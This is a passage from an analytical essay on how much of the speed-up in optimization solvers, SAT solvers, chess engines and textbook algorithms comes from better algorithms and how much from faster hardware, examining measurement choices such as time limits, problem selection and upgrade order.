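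The figure for machines is higher than two other measures of hardware progress would suggest. SPECint scores, growing at 52% a year, would have given a factor of about 530 over the same period, and a doubling every two years would have given only 180.

The New York Times soon reported the claim. It quoted Ed Lazowska, co-chair of the working group behind the report, as saying that better algorithms "make even the exponential gains of Moore's Law look trivial", according to *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law*, a post by his department at the University of Washington.

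The numbers almost certainly come from Bixby. The lecture by Borndörfer and Grötschel (2012), *Mathematics of Infrastructure Planning (ADM III)*, says that it relies on Bixby's information and some of his slides. Bixby (2017), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, describes a test that matches them. He ran successive versions of CPLEX on the same 2-gigahertz Pentium 4, using one production-planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours, and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds, so the algorithms had become about 43,500 times faster.

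If a 1988 computer was 1,000 times slower than the Pentium, a run that took 29.8 days on the Pentium would have taken 82 years on the older machine. Grötschel's starting point of 82 years therefore appears to be a later calculation, not a run or forecast from 1988. The algorithm factor was measured on fixed hardware, but for only one model.

### Averages over many linear programs

Bixby also tested many models, and the average gain was much smaller. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports that between 1988 and 2004 algorithms improved by a factor of 3,300 and machines by a factor of 1,600, which is 1.66 times a year for algorithms and 1.59 for machines. Bixby describes the gain from algorithms as "far in excess of" the gain from machines, but it is only twice as large, compared with 43 times as large in Grötschel's example.

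The gap is probably due mainly to model size. *Progress in Linear and Integer Programming and Emergence of Constraint Programming* (Lustig, 2003) reports times for a family of military airlift models that differ mainly in how many time periods they cover. Lustig worked for ILOG, which then owned CPLEX.

| Constraints | 1988 version (seconds) | 2002 version (seconds) | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
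| 2,953 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 16,558 | 208.9 | 2.6 | 80 |
| 49,944 | 15,892 | 39.1 | 406 |
| 114,944 | 335,292 | 197.8 | 1,695 |

The old version's running time grew roughly with the square of the number of time periods, while the new version's grew roughly in proportion to that number, so the speed-up increases without limit as the models grow. Bixby's production model has more than three times as many constraints as the largest model here.

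The hardware factor also varies with the algorithm. In tests on 680 linear programs, Lustig found that algorithms had improved 960-fold counting only simplex methods, and 2,360-fold including barrier methods. Faster machines had sped up simplex methods 800-fold but barrier methods 13,000-fold. Most of the work in barrier methods is large blocks of arithmetic that processors can do in parallel, whereas nobody has had much success parallelizing the simplex method. On these figures, algorithms improved slightly more than hardware for simplex methods but much less for barrier methods.

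The choice of years also favours algorithms. The comparison begins in 1988, just before the burst of work that followed Karmarkar's paper, and ends when that burst ended. By Bixby's account, the standard algorithms for linear programs made no significant progress between 2004 and about 2015, so progress in the main example had stopped six years before PCAST published its claim in 2010.

The first version of CPLEX may also have been a weak reference algorithm. It grew out of a classroom program that Bixby had begun on a personal computer in 1983. In a 1986 comparison that he cites, the best solver for personal computers was 166 times slower than IBM's mainframe solver. The mainframe's faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 15, and better software accounted for the remaining factor of 11. If CPLEX started similarly far behind, some of its later improvement came from catching up with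 existing methods.

### Runs that never finish

PCAST also cited an algorithmic improvement of about 30,000 times for mixed-integer programs between 1991 and 2008. This figure comes from a test that Bixby ran in late 2007 with 1,892 real models and twelve versions of CPLEX, all on identical machines. He stopped each run after 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours. For each pair of consecutive versions, he took the models that at least one of the two had solved, counted an unfinished run as 30,000 seconds, and calculated the geometric mean of the speed-ups. Multiplying these means gave 29,530.

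A single version in 1998 made the solver more than 10 times faster. Bixby explains that researchers had published thirty years of useful theory, including many kinds of cutting planes, but commercial solvers used almost none of it, so his team set out to add as much as possible. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test in which Bixby and a colleague switched off one kind of cut at a time. Performance fell most without the cuts that Ralph Gomory had published by 1960. A chart of solver speed therefore shows when companies adopted ideas, which can be decades after researchers published them.

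The multiplication is harder to defend. Andrea Lodi compared the first and last of these versions directly on 1,734 models and found a mean speed-up of only 67.9. The two results differ by a factor of more than 400, and unfinished runs affect both. The 1991 version solved only 15% of the models within 30,000 seconds, while the 2007 version solved 67%. If a run that would have taken years is counted as eight hours, the speed-up found by direct comparison is far too low. Bixby's chain avoids some of this problem, but its models change at each link and become harder over time. Multiplying the links assumes that an improvement measured on the easy models of 1993 would have been the same on the hard models of 2007.

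At SPECint's growth rates, hardware became about 350 times faster between 1991 and 2007. Algorithms therefore improved much less than hardware by the direct comparison, but much more by the chained one.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) notes that Bixby's time limit makes the older versions look better than they were, so his estimate is conservative in that respect. It also notes that he was running a solver company and had an incentive to show progress.

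Bixby later extended the chain with Gurobi's versions and reached a factor of about 1.3 million since 1991. He calculated that 2017 software on a 1991 machine would run about 300 times as fast as 1991 software on a 2017 machine, which implies that machines had improved about 4,300-fold. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, uses a similar figure for solvers, 780,000 from 1991 to 2015, but puts the hardware gain from 1993 to 2015 at 570,000. By these figures, hardware improved slightly faster than algorithms, by a factor of 1.83 a year compared with 1.76. A hardware factor that large probably describes the fastest supercomputers, which have many thousands of processors. The paper multiplies the two factors to get 450 billion, but few users could expect a speed-up close to that because solvers can't make good use of so many processors.

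### From 2001 to 2020

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured hardware and algorithms separately and reported unfinished runs apart from the average. To measure hardware, they compared a Pentium III of the kind sold around 2001 with a recent eight-core Intel Core i7. On 33 linear programs, the same barrier code ran an average of 21 times faster on the new machine, with speedups ranging from 16 to 47. They also ran 16 network problems with a part of CPLEX that had apparently not changed in twenty years. According to a talk on the study, these took an average of 1,146 seconds on the old machine and 56 on the new one, again a factor of about 20. When other programs kept the remaining cores busy, the new machine took 121 seconds, and the speedup fell below 10.

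To measure the improvement in algorithms, they ran both generations of solvers on the new machine. For each problem, they compared the fastest result from any solver of around 2001 with the fastest from any solver of around 2020. This makes sense because different solvers are best for different problems, and their speeds on the same problem sometimes differ by a factor of 1,000.

Most of the linear programs came from public benchmarks, but three were energy models that no benchmark had included. The mixed-integer programs came from three editions of MIPLIB, a public library of test problems. The team left out problems that were too quick to time accurately, and mixed-integer problems that no new solver could finish within six hours. It gave the old solvers 24 hours.

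| | Linear programs | Mixed-integer programs |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tested | 60 | 339 |
| Solved by both generations | 56 | 105 |
| Speed-up from algorithms, on those problems | 9 | 50 |
| Speed-up from hardware | 20 | 20 |
| Combined speed-up | 180 | 1,000 |

Over twenty years, algorithms improved faster than hardware for mixed-integer programs (22% a year against 16%) but more slowly for linear programs (12% a year). All three rates are much slower than doubling every two years, which would give a factor of about 1,000 over the same period. On problems that both the old and new solvers could solve, the combined gains from hardware and algorithms kept up with Moore's Law only for mixed-integer programs.

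Some of the algorithm factor is really a gain from hardware. The new solvers could use all eight cores, while the old ones mostly ran on one. The old programs were also built for 32-bit processors, so they couldn't use the newer chip's extra instructions or more than 4 gigabytes of memory. In addition, vendors have tuned their solvers on MIPLIB problems for years, which Koch and colleagues concede may exaggerate progress. (Berthold works for FICO, which sells one of the solvers.)

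### What an unsolved problem can show

Koch and colleagues argue that their averages nevertheless "considerably underestimate" progress in algorithms. MIPLIB's 2017 benchmark has 240 problems, including 149 that no old solver could solve in a full day on the modern machine. The new solvers solved these 149 in 104 seconds on average.

The difficulty is how to include such problems in an average, because nobody knows the old running time. It could be two days or a million years. A common solution is to count an unfinished run as the time limit, or as ten or a hundred times the limit as a penalty. Koch and colleagues tried several of these rules on the 2017 benchmark:

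| Time limit | Counted as the limit | Counted as 10 times the limit | Counted as 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

The solvers and problems are the same throughout, so the range from 37 to 8,125 comes entirely from the scoring rule. For this reason they refused to combine solved and unsolved problems into one number. They also rejected dividing 24 hours by 104 seconds to claim an 830-fold speed-up.

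The figure of 830 is meaningless as an estimate, but an unfinished run does establish a minimum speed-up. The new solvers finished 123 of the 149 problems in under ten minutes. The old solvers had not solved any of these after 24 hours, so each speed-up is at least 144. Since 123 is more than half of the benchmark's 240 problems, the overall median speed-up is also at least 144. That is seven times the gain from hardware, and it supports the claim that 50 is too low for this set of problems.

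The measured gain depends on the set of problems, though. The 2017 benchmark included only problems that at least one solver of that time could solve within four hours and that took half of those solvers at least ten seconds. This favours problems that became solvable recently. People also write models that they expect their solvers to handle, so a collection of the problems companies were solving in 2001 would contain far fewer that the solvers of 2001 failed to solve. A factor of about 50 is the better guide for problems from 2001, while the gain on today's problems is at least 144-fold and possibly far more.

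Another way to compare hardware with algorithms is to count how many more problems each makes solvable. Giving the old solvers 24 hours instead of two, which is equivalent to making the machine 12 times faster, let them solve only 14 more problems. Replacing them with new solvers on the same machine added 234 mixed-integer problems. The team had excluded problems that the new solvers failed on, but there were only 12 of these, too few to explain the difference. Branch and bound can take exponentially long, so a machine that is 12 times faster barely helps with a hard problem, whereas a good cutting plane can remove most of the branches.

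The argument is much weaker for linear programs. Given enough time and memory, the old solvers finished every linear program in the test that the new ones could solve. The main change has been in the size of the programs that can be solved, and much of that comes from computers having more memory. One model from 2008, with 29 million variables, needed about 256 gigabytes of memory, which few computers had. The first solution, in 2009, took 139 days. A later machine with 88 cores and modern software solved it in 16.5 hours.

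### Graphics processors

Progress in linear programming resumed after about 2015. Bixby estimates that simplex methods became about three times faster on large models by 2022. Huang and colleagues describe new competition from Chinese solvers such as COPT, some of which now rank near the top of public benchmarks. The larger change has been the use of GPUs, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists as one source of continuing progress.

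In 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used GPUs. GPUs suit regular calculations that can run at the same time, but the simplex method takes small steps one after another. Both simplex and barrier methods also have to solve sparse, irregular systems of equations.

Researchers therefore turned to the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, or PDHG, which was already used in image processing and suits the GPU. It keeps a trial plan, along with a trial price for each resource. In the workshop example, if the plan needs more boards than there are, the method raises the price of boards a little. It then shifts the plan a little toward whichever product earns the most after paying for its boards and painting at current prices. It repeats these two adjustments until the plan and prices settle. PDHG is a first-order method, meaning that it uses only slopes and never solves a system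 of equations. Each step mostly multiplies the table of coefficients by a list of numbers, which a GPU can do by dividing the work among its units.

PDHG needs many more steps than a barrier method and usually gives a less precise answer. In 2021 David Applegate and colleagues adapted PDHG into a practical solver for large linear programs, and GPU versions such as cuPDLP.jl followed. *HPR-LP* (2024) presents a solver based on a related first-order method, and *Using a MIP Solver as a PDHG-Based MIP Heuristic* (2026) extends the approach to find good solutions to mixed-integer programs.

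As with lower precision on AI chips, such a gain is hard to divide between hardware and algorithms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simplex method takes 1,000 seconds on either an ordinary processor or a GPU, while PDHG takes 2,000 seconds on the processor and 50 on the GPU. Moving from the simplex method on the processor to PDHG on the GPU gives a 20-fold speed-up. If the chip is changed first, the running time stays the same, so the whole speed-up comes from the new algorithm. But if the algorithm is changed first, the running time doubles, and the GPU then makes the program 40 times faster.

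## Logic solvers and chess engines: old programs on new machines

Logic solving and chess have long records of public competitions, and in both fields researchers and hobbyists have tested old and new programs on old and new machines.

### Boolean satisfiability

A Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT problem, is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. The task is to find values that meet every condition, or to show that none exist. Each condition, called a clause, gives several options, at least one of which must hold. Suppose a host is deciding whether to invite Ann, Ben and Cleo:

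- Ann comes, or Ben comes.
- Ann stays away, or Cleo comes. (Ann won't come without Cleo.)
- Ben stays away, or Cleo stays away. (They don't get along.)

Two of the eight possible guest lists work: Ann with Cleo, or Ben alone. Every extra guest doubles the number of lists, so a solver can't try them all when there are many guests.

In the early 1990s most solvers used a method called DPLL. It guesses a value, follows the consequences, and goes back to change a guess when it reaches a contradiction. If it guesses that the host invites Ann, the second clause forces the host to invite Cleo, and the third then rules out Ben. In the late 1990s conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, replaced DPLL. When a CDCL solver reaches a contradiction, it works out which guesses caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination, so it doesn't repeat the mistake elsewhere in the search.

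### The time-leap challenge

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared new solvers on an old computer with old solvers on a new one. The old computer, from 1999, had a 467-megahertz Pentium III and 1.5 gigabytes of memory. The new one, from 2019, had 3-gigahertz Xeon server processors and 128 gigabytes of memory. The test set was 200 problems sampled from competitions in 2009 and 2012. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory per problem.

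| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| Siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, and the old solvers on the new computer solved 80. Each side solved 124 if we count every problem that at least one of its three solvers solved. Fichte and his co-authors concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

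The choice of problems probably helped the new solvers. Fichte's team rejected one set from the early 1990s because Glucose solved almost every problem in it in under a second, and passed over recent competition problems partly because many were too large for the old computer. The old machine would have done worst on those large problems. The team also left out solvers that use several cores, which removed one of the main advantages of new hardware. Doubling the memory limit made little difference in the few cases where they tried it.

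The choice of old solvers, by contrast, favored hardware. All three already used clause learning, the biggest single advance in the field, so the contest did not count the gain from it. Solvers from before that advance, such as SATO, solved fewer than 20 of the problems even on the new computer, and the new solvers would have beaten them easily.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth has written solvers in the style of several eras, all programmed in the same way, and Fichte's team ran these too. On the new computer, Knuth's basic DPLL solver finished 4 problems and his CDCL solver finished 98. On the old computer, they finished 6 and 31. Switching from DPLL to CDCL therefore added 94 problems on the new computer and 25 on the old one.

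New solvers also seem to depend on new machines in less obvious ways. MapleSat, which won the 2019 competition, solved the most problems on the new computer but the fewest of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation but suspected that its developers had tuned it heavily to modern hardware.

### Which upgrade comes first

The averages show why it is so hard to divide the credit:

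| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| **Old solvers** | 53 | 80 |
| **New solvers** | 94 | 191 |

Upgrading both the computer and the solvers adds 138 solved problems, but the share credited to algorithms depends on which upgrade is counted first, even though the measurements are the same. If the computer is counted first, it adds 27 problems and the new solvers add the other 111, so algorithms get 80% of the credit. If the solvers are counted first, they add 41 and the new computer adds the other 97, so algorithms get only 30%.

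The new computer alone raises the count by a factor of 1.5, and the new solvers alone raise it by 1.8. Together they raise it by a factor of 3.6, which is more than the product of the separate factors, 2.7.

One solution is to average over every possible order, which gives what economists call Shapley values. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) uses them to divide credit for better image classifiers. In the SAT experiment, this method gives algorithms 55% of the credit. It's a reasonable convention if someone needs a single number, but it evenly splits the credit for 70 of the 138 extra problems, which were solved only when both the solver and the computer were new.

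### How faster computers improve chess engines

Chess players and chess programs, called engines, have Elo ratings calculated from the results of their games. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. A player rated *d* Elo points above an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the game points, which is 76% for a lead of 200 and 91% for a lead of 400. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1997, had a rating of about 2850.

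A chess engine looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then scores the positions it reaches. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses the example of a simplified game with ten possible moves at each turn. Looking four turns ahead in that game means considering 10,000 positions, and looking six turns ahead means considering a million. An engine therefore needs many times more computation to look a little further ahead.

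In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) measured how computation affects ratings by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of a leading free engine, could search before each move. Each row below uses a sixteenth of the computation of the row above.

| Positions searched per move | Elo rating | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 97 |
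| 68,000 | 2802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 899 |

The engine was playing slower copies of itself, and such matches tend to exaggerate differences in rating. Still, it is clear enough that more computation helps a slow engine enormously and a fast one only a little. How much of the improvement is credited to hardware therefore depends on how fast the engine is at the start of the comparison.

### New engines on old computers

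Deep Blue had 30 ordinary processors and 480 custom chess chips. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimated that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a single 486, an ordinary desktop processor from 1994. That estimate used instructions per second, a general measure of processor speed, to infer how fast the engine would run on old processors. For the 2021 test, Hippke looked up how many positions Stockfish actually searches per second on old PCs, and the date moved to 1997. Thompson and colleagues still quote the 1994 version. The best engines available for PCs at the time didn't reach Kasparov's level until about 2006, so by this test better algorithms were equivalent to roughly ten years of hardware progress.

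*Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014) reports a more direct match, played in 2014 after two strong players had claimed that engines improved only because computers did. The new engine, Komodo 8, ran on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a top engine of 2006, on a quad-core PC about 50 times faster. Komodo won 5–1. Six games are very few, and the article appeared on the website of ChessBase, which was selling Komodo. But with a 50-fold hardware handicap, Komodo could be much weaker than the score suggests and still have better software than Shredder.

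### Old engines on new computers

The reverse test can give a very different answer. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered up to $10,000 for a pair of matches. In the first, the old engine runs on its own old computer, and the new engine gets less and less computation until the two are equal. In the second, the new engine runs on its own new computer, and the old engine gets more and more. Christiano expected the second match to show a larger gain, because programmers design new engines to play at the level new computers allow. That gain would include both improvements that help on any machine and those that suit only a bigger one.

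Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, took up part of the challenge with Rebel 6, a strong engine from the mid-1990s. Stockfish 13 searching 20,000 positions per move played about as well as Rebel searching 16 million, so the better algorithm reduced the number of positions needed by a factor of 800.

With equal computation on a modern server, Rebel lost 1,893 of 1,911 games against Stockfish and drew the other 18, which puts it 941 rating points behind. Hippke estimated that giving Rebel about 200 times the computation it had in the 1990s raised its rating by only 274 points. If every further 200-fold increase added another 274, Rebel would need about 80 million times as much computation as Stockfish to match it, and diminishing returns would raise that figure. The algorithm factor is therefore 800 at one level of play and at least tens of millions at the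 other.

Hippke attributes 23% of the progress in rating points since 1994 to hardware and 77% to algorithms. The split is fragile because Rebel's old rating comes from a 1996 Swedish list and Stockfish's from a modern one. If the two scales are 100 points apart, hardware's share could be as low as 16% or as high as 28%. The split also assumes that the hardware is upgraded before the algorithms, and the SAT results show how much the order can matter.

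A second test covered a shorter period. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those eight years, the best processor under $1,000 became about 8 times faster at running the engine. That is a doubling every 1.6 years for algorithms and every 2.7 years for hardware.

Hippke estimates from this test that hardware accounts for 30–50% of the improvement, because the faster processor would close 189 points of a gap that is 379 points on a public rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests. But those gaps compare the two versions on equal hardware, so the gain from hardware should be added to them. Hardware's share is then between 23% and 33%.

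*Software vs hardware* (Uski, 2022) cites an estimate from the Stockfish community that between 2010 and 2022 software improvements made the chess engine about 400 times more efficient, while top processors became about 10 times faster.

Other methods put hardware well ahead. Thompson and colleagues collected results for engines from 1957 to 2019 and found that differences in computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings, with 242 points for each tenfold increase. They suggest that the remaining 12% includes algorithmic improvements that don't depend on computing power. I don't

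 think the 12% can stand for the contribution of algorithms, though. Better programs and faster computers arrived together over those six decades, and a correlation credits computing power with any improvement that happened to rise alongside it. Erdil and Besiroglu cite another analysis, by Tom Adamczewski, which found hardware about twice as important as software in chess. Tests that hold the computer fixed are better evidence about algorithms, but they still depend on the level of play and the order of the upgrades.

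### Memory, instructions and cores

Since version 12, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network, so both of Hippke's tests with Stockfish 13 include this network. The network also works on very slow machines. In *Old code (dedicated comp) vs New code (Stockfish) Tournament*, Petersen ran Stockfish 12 with its network on a 45-megahertz processor of the Motorola 68000 family, against the Tasc R30, an old computer built only for chess. Stockfish scored 41.5 out of 42 points.

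Petersen gave Stockfish 8 megabytes just to store positions it had already searched. A typical 486 had 4 to 8 megabytes in total, and participants in the forum discussion *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* expected memory to be the obstacle to loading Stockfish's neural network on one. A better algorithm gives no speed-up on a machine that lacks the memory to run it.

Engines with larger networks are even harder to run on old machines. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which is built around a large network, loses more strength than Stockfish 8 on slow processors, and some versions may not run at all. On a 200-megahertz Pentium, Leela would need about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach the same rating.

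The instructions a processor supports also matter. Hippke had to use versions of Stockfish 8 recompiled for old processors, which lack some of the instructions the engine normally uses. Modern processors can apply one instruction to many numbers at once, which suits neural networks particularly well. In a reply to Uski, one programmer called the relationship between engines and hardware "co-evolution".

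Old programs can't use everything a new machine offers. Silver owned Shredder 8, the best engine of 2004, but chose the 2006 version because Shredder 8 could run on only one core. Suppose a new computer has eight cores, each 10 times as fast as the old computer's single core. A program that uses one core becomes 10 times faster, while one that uses all eight well could become nearly 80 times faster. The hardware factor therefore depends on which program is used to measure it.

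Neural networks also make it harder to separate algorithmic gains from hardware gains, because they are trained on modern computers and a test of the finished engine on an old machine doesn't count that computation. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge gained through training if it took more computation than the old engine's developers could have obtained. By that standard, some of the gain credited to Stockfish 13's algorithms is due to hardware.

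### Grace's survey of six domains

Before most of these experiments, Grace (2013) gathered the existing evidence in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, lists the domains as SAT solvers, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, factoring large numbers, mixed-integer programming, and some forms of machine learning.

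Grace estimated that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. This is a much more modest claim than Grötschel's, in whose example algorithms improved far more than hardware. Grace also found that improvement usually came in small steps, which formed a fairly smooth curve over several years.

The data are weak, and Grace acknowledged that they are noisy. Some of the domains also drew attention because they had improved. AI Impacts, a research project that maintains a summary of the survey, gives mixed-integer programming as an example and notes that progress on other optimization problems has been less consistent. The physics simulations have the same problem. For machine learning, the survey tracked percentage accuracy, which can't show how much computation a better method saves. AI Impacts has not updated the findings to cover anything after 2013,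 so they omit most of the recent progress in AI.

Later experiments covered three of the six domains with better controls, and algorithms did at least as well as hardware in each. Algorithms contributed a factor of 50 and hardware a factor of 20 for mixed-integer programs, the two nearly tied for SAT, and algorithms contributed a factor of 32 and hardware a factor of 8 for recent versions of Stockfish. Algorithms probably compared this well partly because processors improved more slowly in the years these experiments covered.

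### Hanson's explanation

If algorithms and hardware improve at similar rates, the similarity needs explaining. The economist Robin Hanson, who saw Grace's findings before publication, pointed out in 2013 that the two industries are very different. Huge companies make hardware through large, coordinated research programmes, while many small groups develop algorithms and copy one another's ideas.

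Hanson preferred the explanation that hardware drives both. There may always be plenty of ideas for better algorithms, but researchers need computing power to test them. Hanson later added a second possibility: people may already know better algorithms that have too much overhead to be useful on small machines, and switch to them as machines grow. MapleSat's poor performance on the 1999 computer fits this second possibility.

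Hanson drew a testable prediction from the theory. Growth in single-core speed had already slowed, but growth in parallel computing had not. Algorithms that run in parallel should therefore keep improving at the old rate, while those that work one step at a time should improve more slowly.

Linear programming fits the prediction fairly well. Progress in the standard methods stalled around 2004, just as processor speeds did, and much of the recent progress has come from methods that suit GPUs.

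The evidence from SAT is mixed. On Fichte's problems and the 2019 computer, the best of the old solvers, from 2003, solved 93, a solver from 2008 solved 178, and the 2019 champion solved 195. The set has only 200 problems, which left little room to improve after 2008, so the smaller gain doesn't necessarily show a sharp slowdown. Biere (2023) ran competition winners from 1992 to 2023 on the same hardware, using problems from seven competitions between 2002 and 2023, and concluded that "SAT solvers are getting faster and faster". Biere develops solvers, including CaDiCaL, and set out to rebut people who doubted this, but the newer problems make his comparison a better test of recent progress than Fichte's.

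Chess goes against the prediction. Stockfish's algorithms improved 32-fold between 2013 and 2021, while single-core speed was growing only about 10% a year. Hanson's broader theory could still be right, because Stockfish's developers test changes by playing thousands of fast games. The games are independent, so extra cores speed up the testing even if the engine runs on only one.

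## Textbook algorithms: 113 problem families and matrix multiplication

Researchers often studied solvers and chess engines because they had improved a lot, so these programs are a poor guide to algorithms in general. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, tried to avoid this bias by collecting the problems that textbooks treat as important. They pointed out that PCAST had based its sweeping claim on linear programming alone. Nobody could rerun thousands of old programs, so they compared algorithms by how the number of steps grows with problem size.

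### How step counts grow

One of their examples is the maximum subarray problem, finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. Suppose a shop's daily profits and losses over a week are 3, −5, 4, −1, 6, −9 and 2. The best stretch is 4, −1, 6, which adds to 9.

Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977 with the obvious solution, which is to add up every possible stretch. A list of *n* numbers has about *n*²/2 stretches, and adding one up takes up to *n* steps, so the work grows as *n*³. Grenander soon reduced this to *n*². One way is to extend each stretch one number at a time and keep a running total instead of restarting the sum. Another researcher, Shamos, reached *n* log *n* by splitting the list in half.

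In 1982 Kadane found a method that reads the list only once. For each day, it records the best total of any stretch ending that day, which is the larger of the day's own figure and that figure plus the previous day's best total. For the shop, these totals are 3, −2, 4, 3, 9, 0 and 2, so the answer is 9.

| Complexity | Steps for 1,000 numbers | Steps for 1 million numbers |
|---|---|---|
| *n*³ | 1 billion | 10¹⁸ |
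| *n*² | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| *n* log *n* | 10,000 | 20 million |
| *n* | 1,000 | 1 million |

These figures ignore constant factors. For example, the brute-force method takes about *n*³/6 additions, but dividing by 6 makes little difference to a trillionfold gap.

### The survey

Sherry and Thompson chose one prominent textbook per decade since the 1960s for each of eleven subfields of computer science, from cryptography to robotics. Some subfields had no textbooks in the early decades, so they ended up with 57 books. They used these to decide which problems mattered, and searched more than 1,137 research papers for improvements. This gave them 113 algorithm families, each containing the methods for one problem, such as sorting a list by comparing its items.

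A new method counts as an improvement only if it has a lower asymptotic complexity in the worst case, meaning on the hardest input of a given size. It must also be exact, meaning it is guaranteed to find the right answer. Saving memory or spreading the same work over several processors does not count.

For a problem of size *n*, the two formulas are:

- improvement = steps the old algorithm takes ÷ steps the new algorithm takes
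- yearly rate = improvement^(1/*t*) − 1, where *t* is the number of years, leaving out any before 1940.

For an input of a million numbers, the improvement for maximum subarray is 10¹⁸ ÷ 10⁶, or a factor of a trillion. Spread over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019, that is 93% a year.

For hardware, Sherry and Thompson used the average growth in SPECint scores from 1978 to 2017. In an earlier draft, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, they put the total gain at about 50,000-fold, or roughly 32% a year.

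| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median family's improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

For most textbook problems, then, PCAST's claim is wrong even at a billion items. The median family overtakes hardware only at about 1.06 trillion.

Improvement rates also varied enormously around the median. Just under half of the families barely improved at any of these sizes. Some of their algorithms may already be optimal, while others may have received little attention or still be extremely slow. At the other extreme, 14% of families improved by more than 1,000% a year.

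Families in that top group typically went from exponential to polynomial time. One of them is matrix chain multiplication, the problem of finding the order of multiplying a row of matrices (tables of numbers) that takes the least arithmetic. Moving the brackets changes the amount of arithmetic but not the result. There are 6.6 billion ways to bracket 21 matrices. A faster method than trying them all is to find the best order for every short stretch of the row and build up the longer ones from those, which takes on the order of 21³, or about 9,000, steps.

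With 1,000 matrices, the number of possible orders has nearly 600 digits. No conceivable computer could try them all, so better hardware could never have replaced the better algorithm. But the yearly rate doesn't mean much here, because nobody could have used the reference algorithm at that size.

The survey also doesn't show whether algorithms or hardware have improved faster lately. SPECint scores have grown much more slowly since 2003 than their long-run average, which should make it easier for algorithms to outpace hardware. But algorithmic discoveries have slowed too. Researchers improved 34% of the known families in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades.

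### Nearest-neighbour search at different sizes

Nearest-neighbour search finds which of *n* stored points is closest to a given location, such as the nearest pharmacy on a map. The simple method checks all *n* distances. Better methods organize the points in advance so that each step rules out about half of the remaining points, and the search takes about log₂ *n* steps.

| Stored points | Simple method | Better method | Speed-up factor | Years for hardware to match, at 32% a year |
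|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 steps | 6.6 steps | 15 | 10 |
| 100 million | 100 million steps | 26.6 steps | about 4 million | 55 |

The same discovery is therefore equivalent to either ten years of hardware progress or more than fifty, depending on the size of the problem. If the complexity has improved at all, a researcher can nearly always show that algorithms beat hardware by choosing a large enough problem.

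The table leaves out the computation needed to organize the points, which is more than one simple search takes, so the better method saves time only over many searches. It also works better for points on a map than for points described by hundreds of numbers, where exact methods lose most of their advantage and practical systems usually return an approximate answer.

### What the step counts leave out

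Ignoring constant factors would exaggerate progress if newer algorithms tended to have larger ones. To check, Sherry and Thompson counted the steps in the pseudocode, the informal program listing that usually accompanies a new algorithm. Counting sort, for example, has complexity *n* but has four loops, so they counted 4*n* steps. They managed this for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, and including the constants barely changed the improvements.

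This is good evidence for those families. But the other 35% probably include the worst cases, as Sherry and Thompson acknowledge, since a complicated algorithm is likely to have a large constant and steps that are hard to count. The number of steps in pseudocode also doesn't determine running time, because some steps take far longer than others.

The worst-case rule can understate progress. Quicksort, one of the most widely used sorting methods, takes about *n*² steps on its worst inputs but about *n* log *n* on ordinary ones. Under the worst-case rule, it counts as no better than bubble sort, a slow method used mainly for teaching.

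SAT solvers do even worse by this rule. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, note that no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve SAT problems with *n* variables in even 1.99999ⁿ steps, whereas trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ. Sherry and Thompson don't count a move from one exponential algorithm to another as an improvement, because large problems remain impossible in the worst case, so none of the progress that Fichte and colleagues measured would count.

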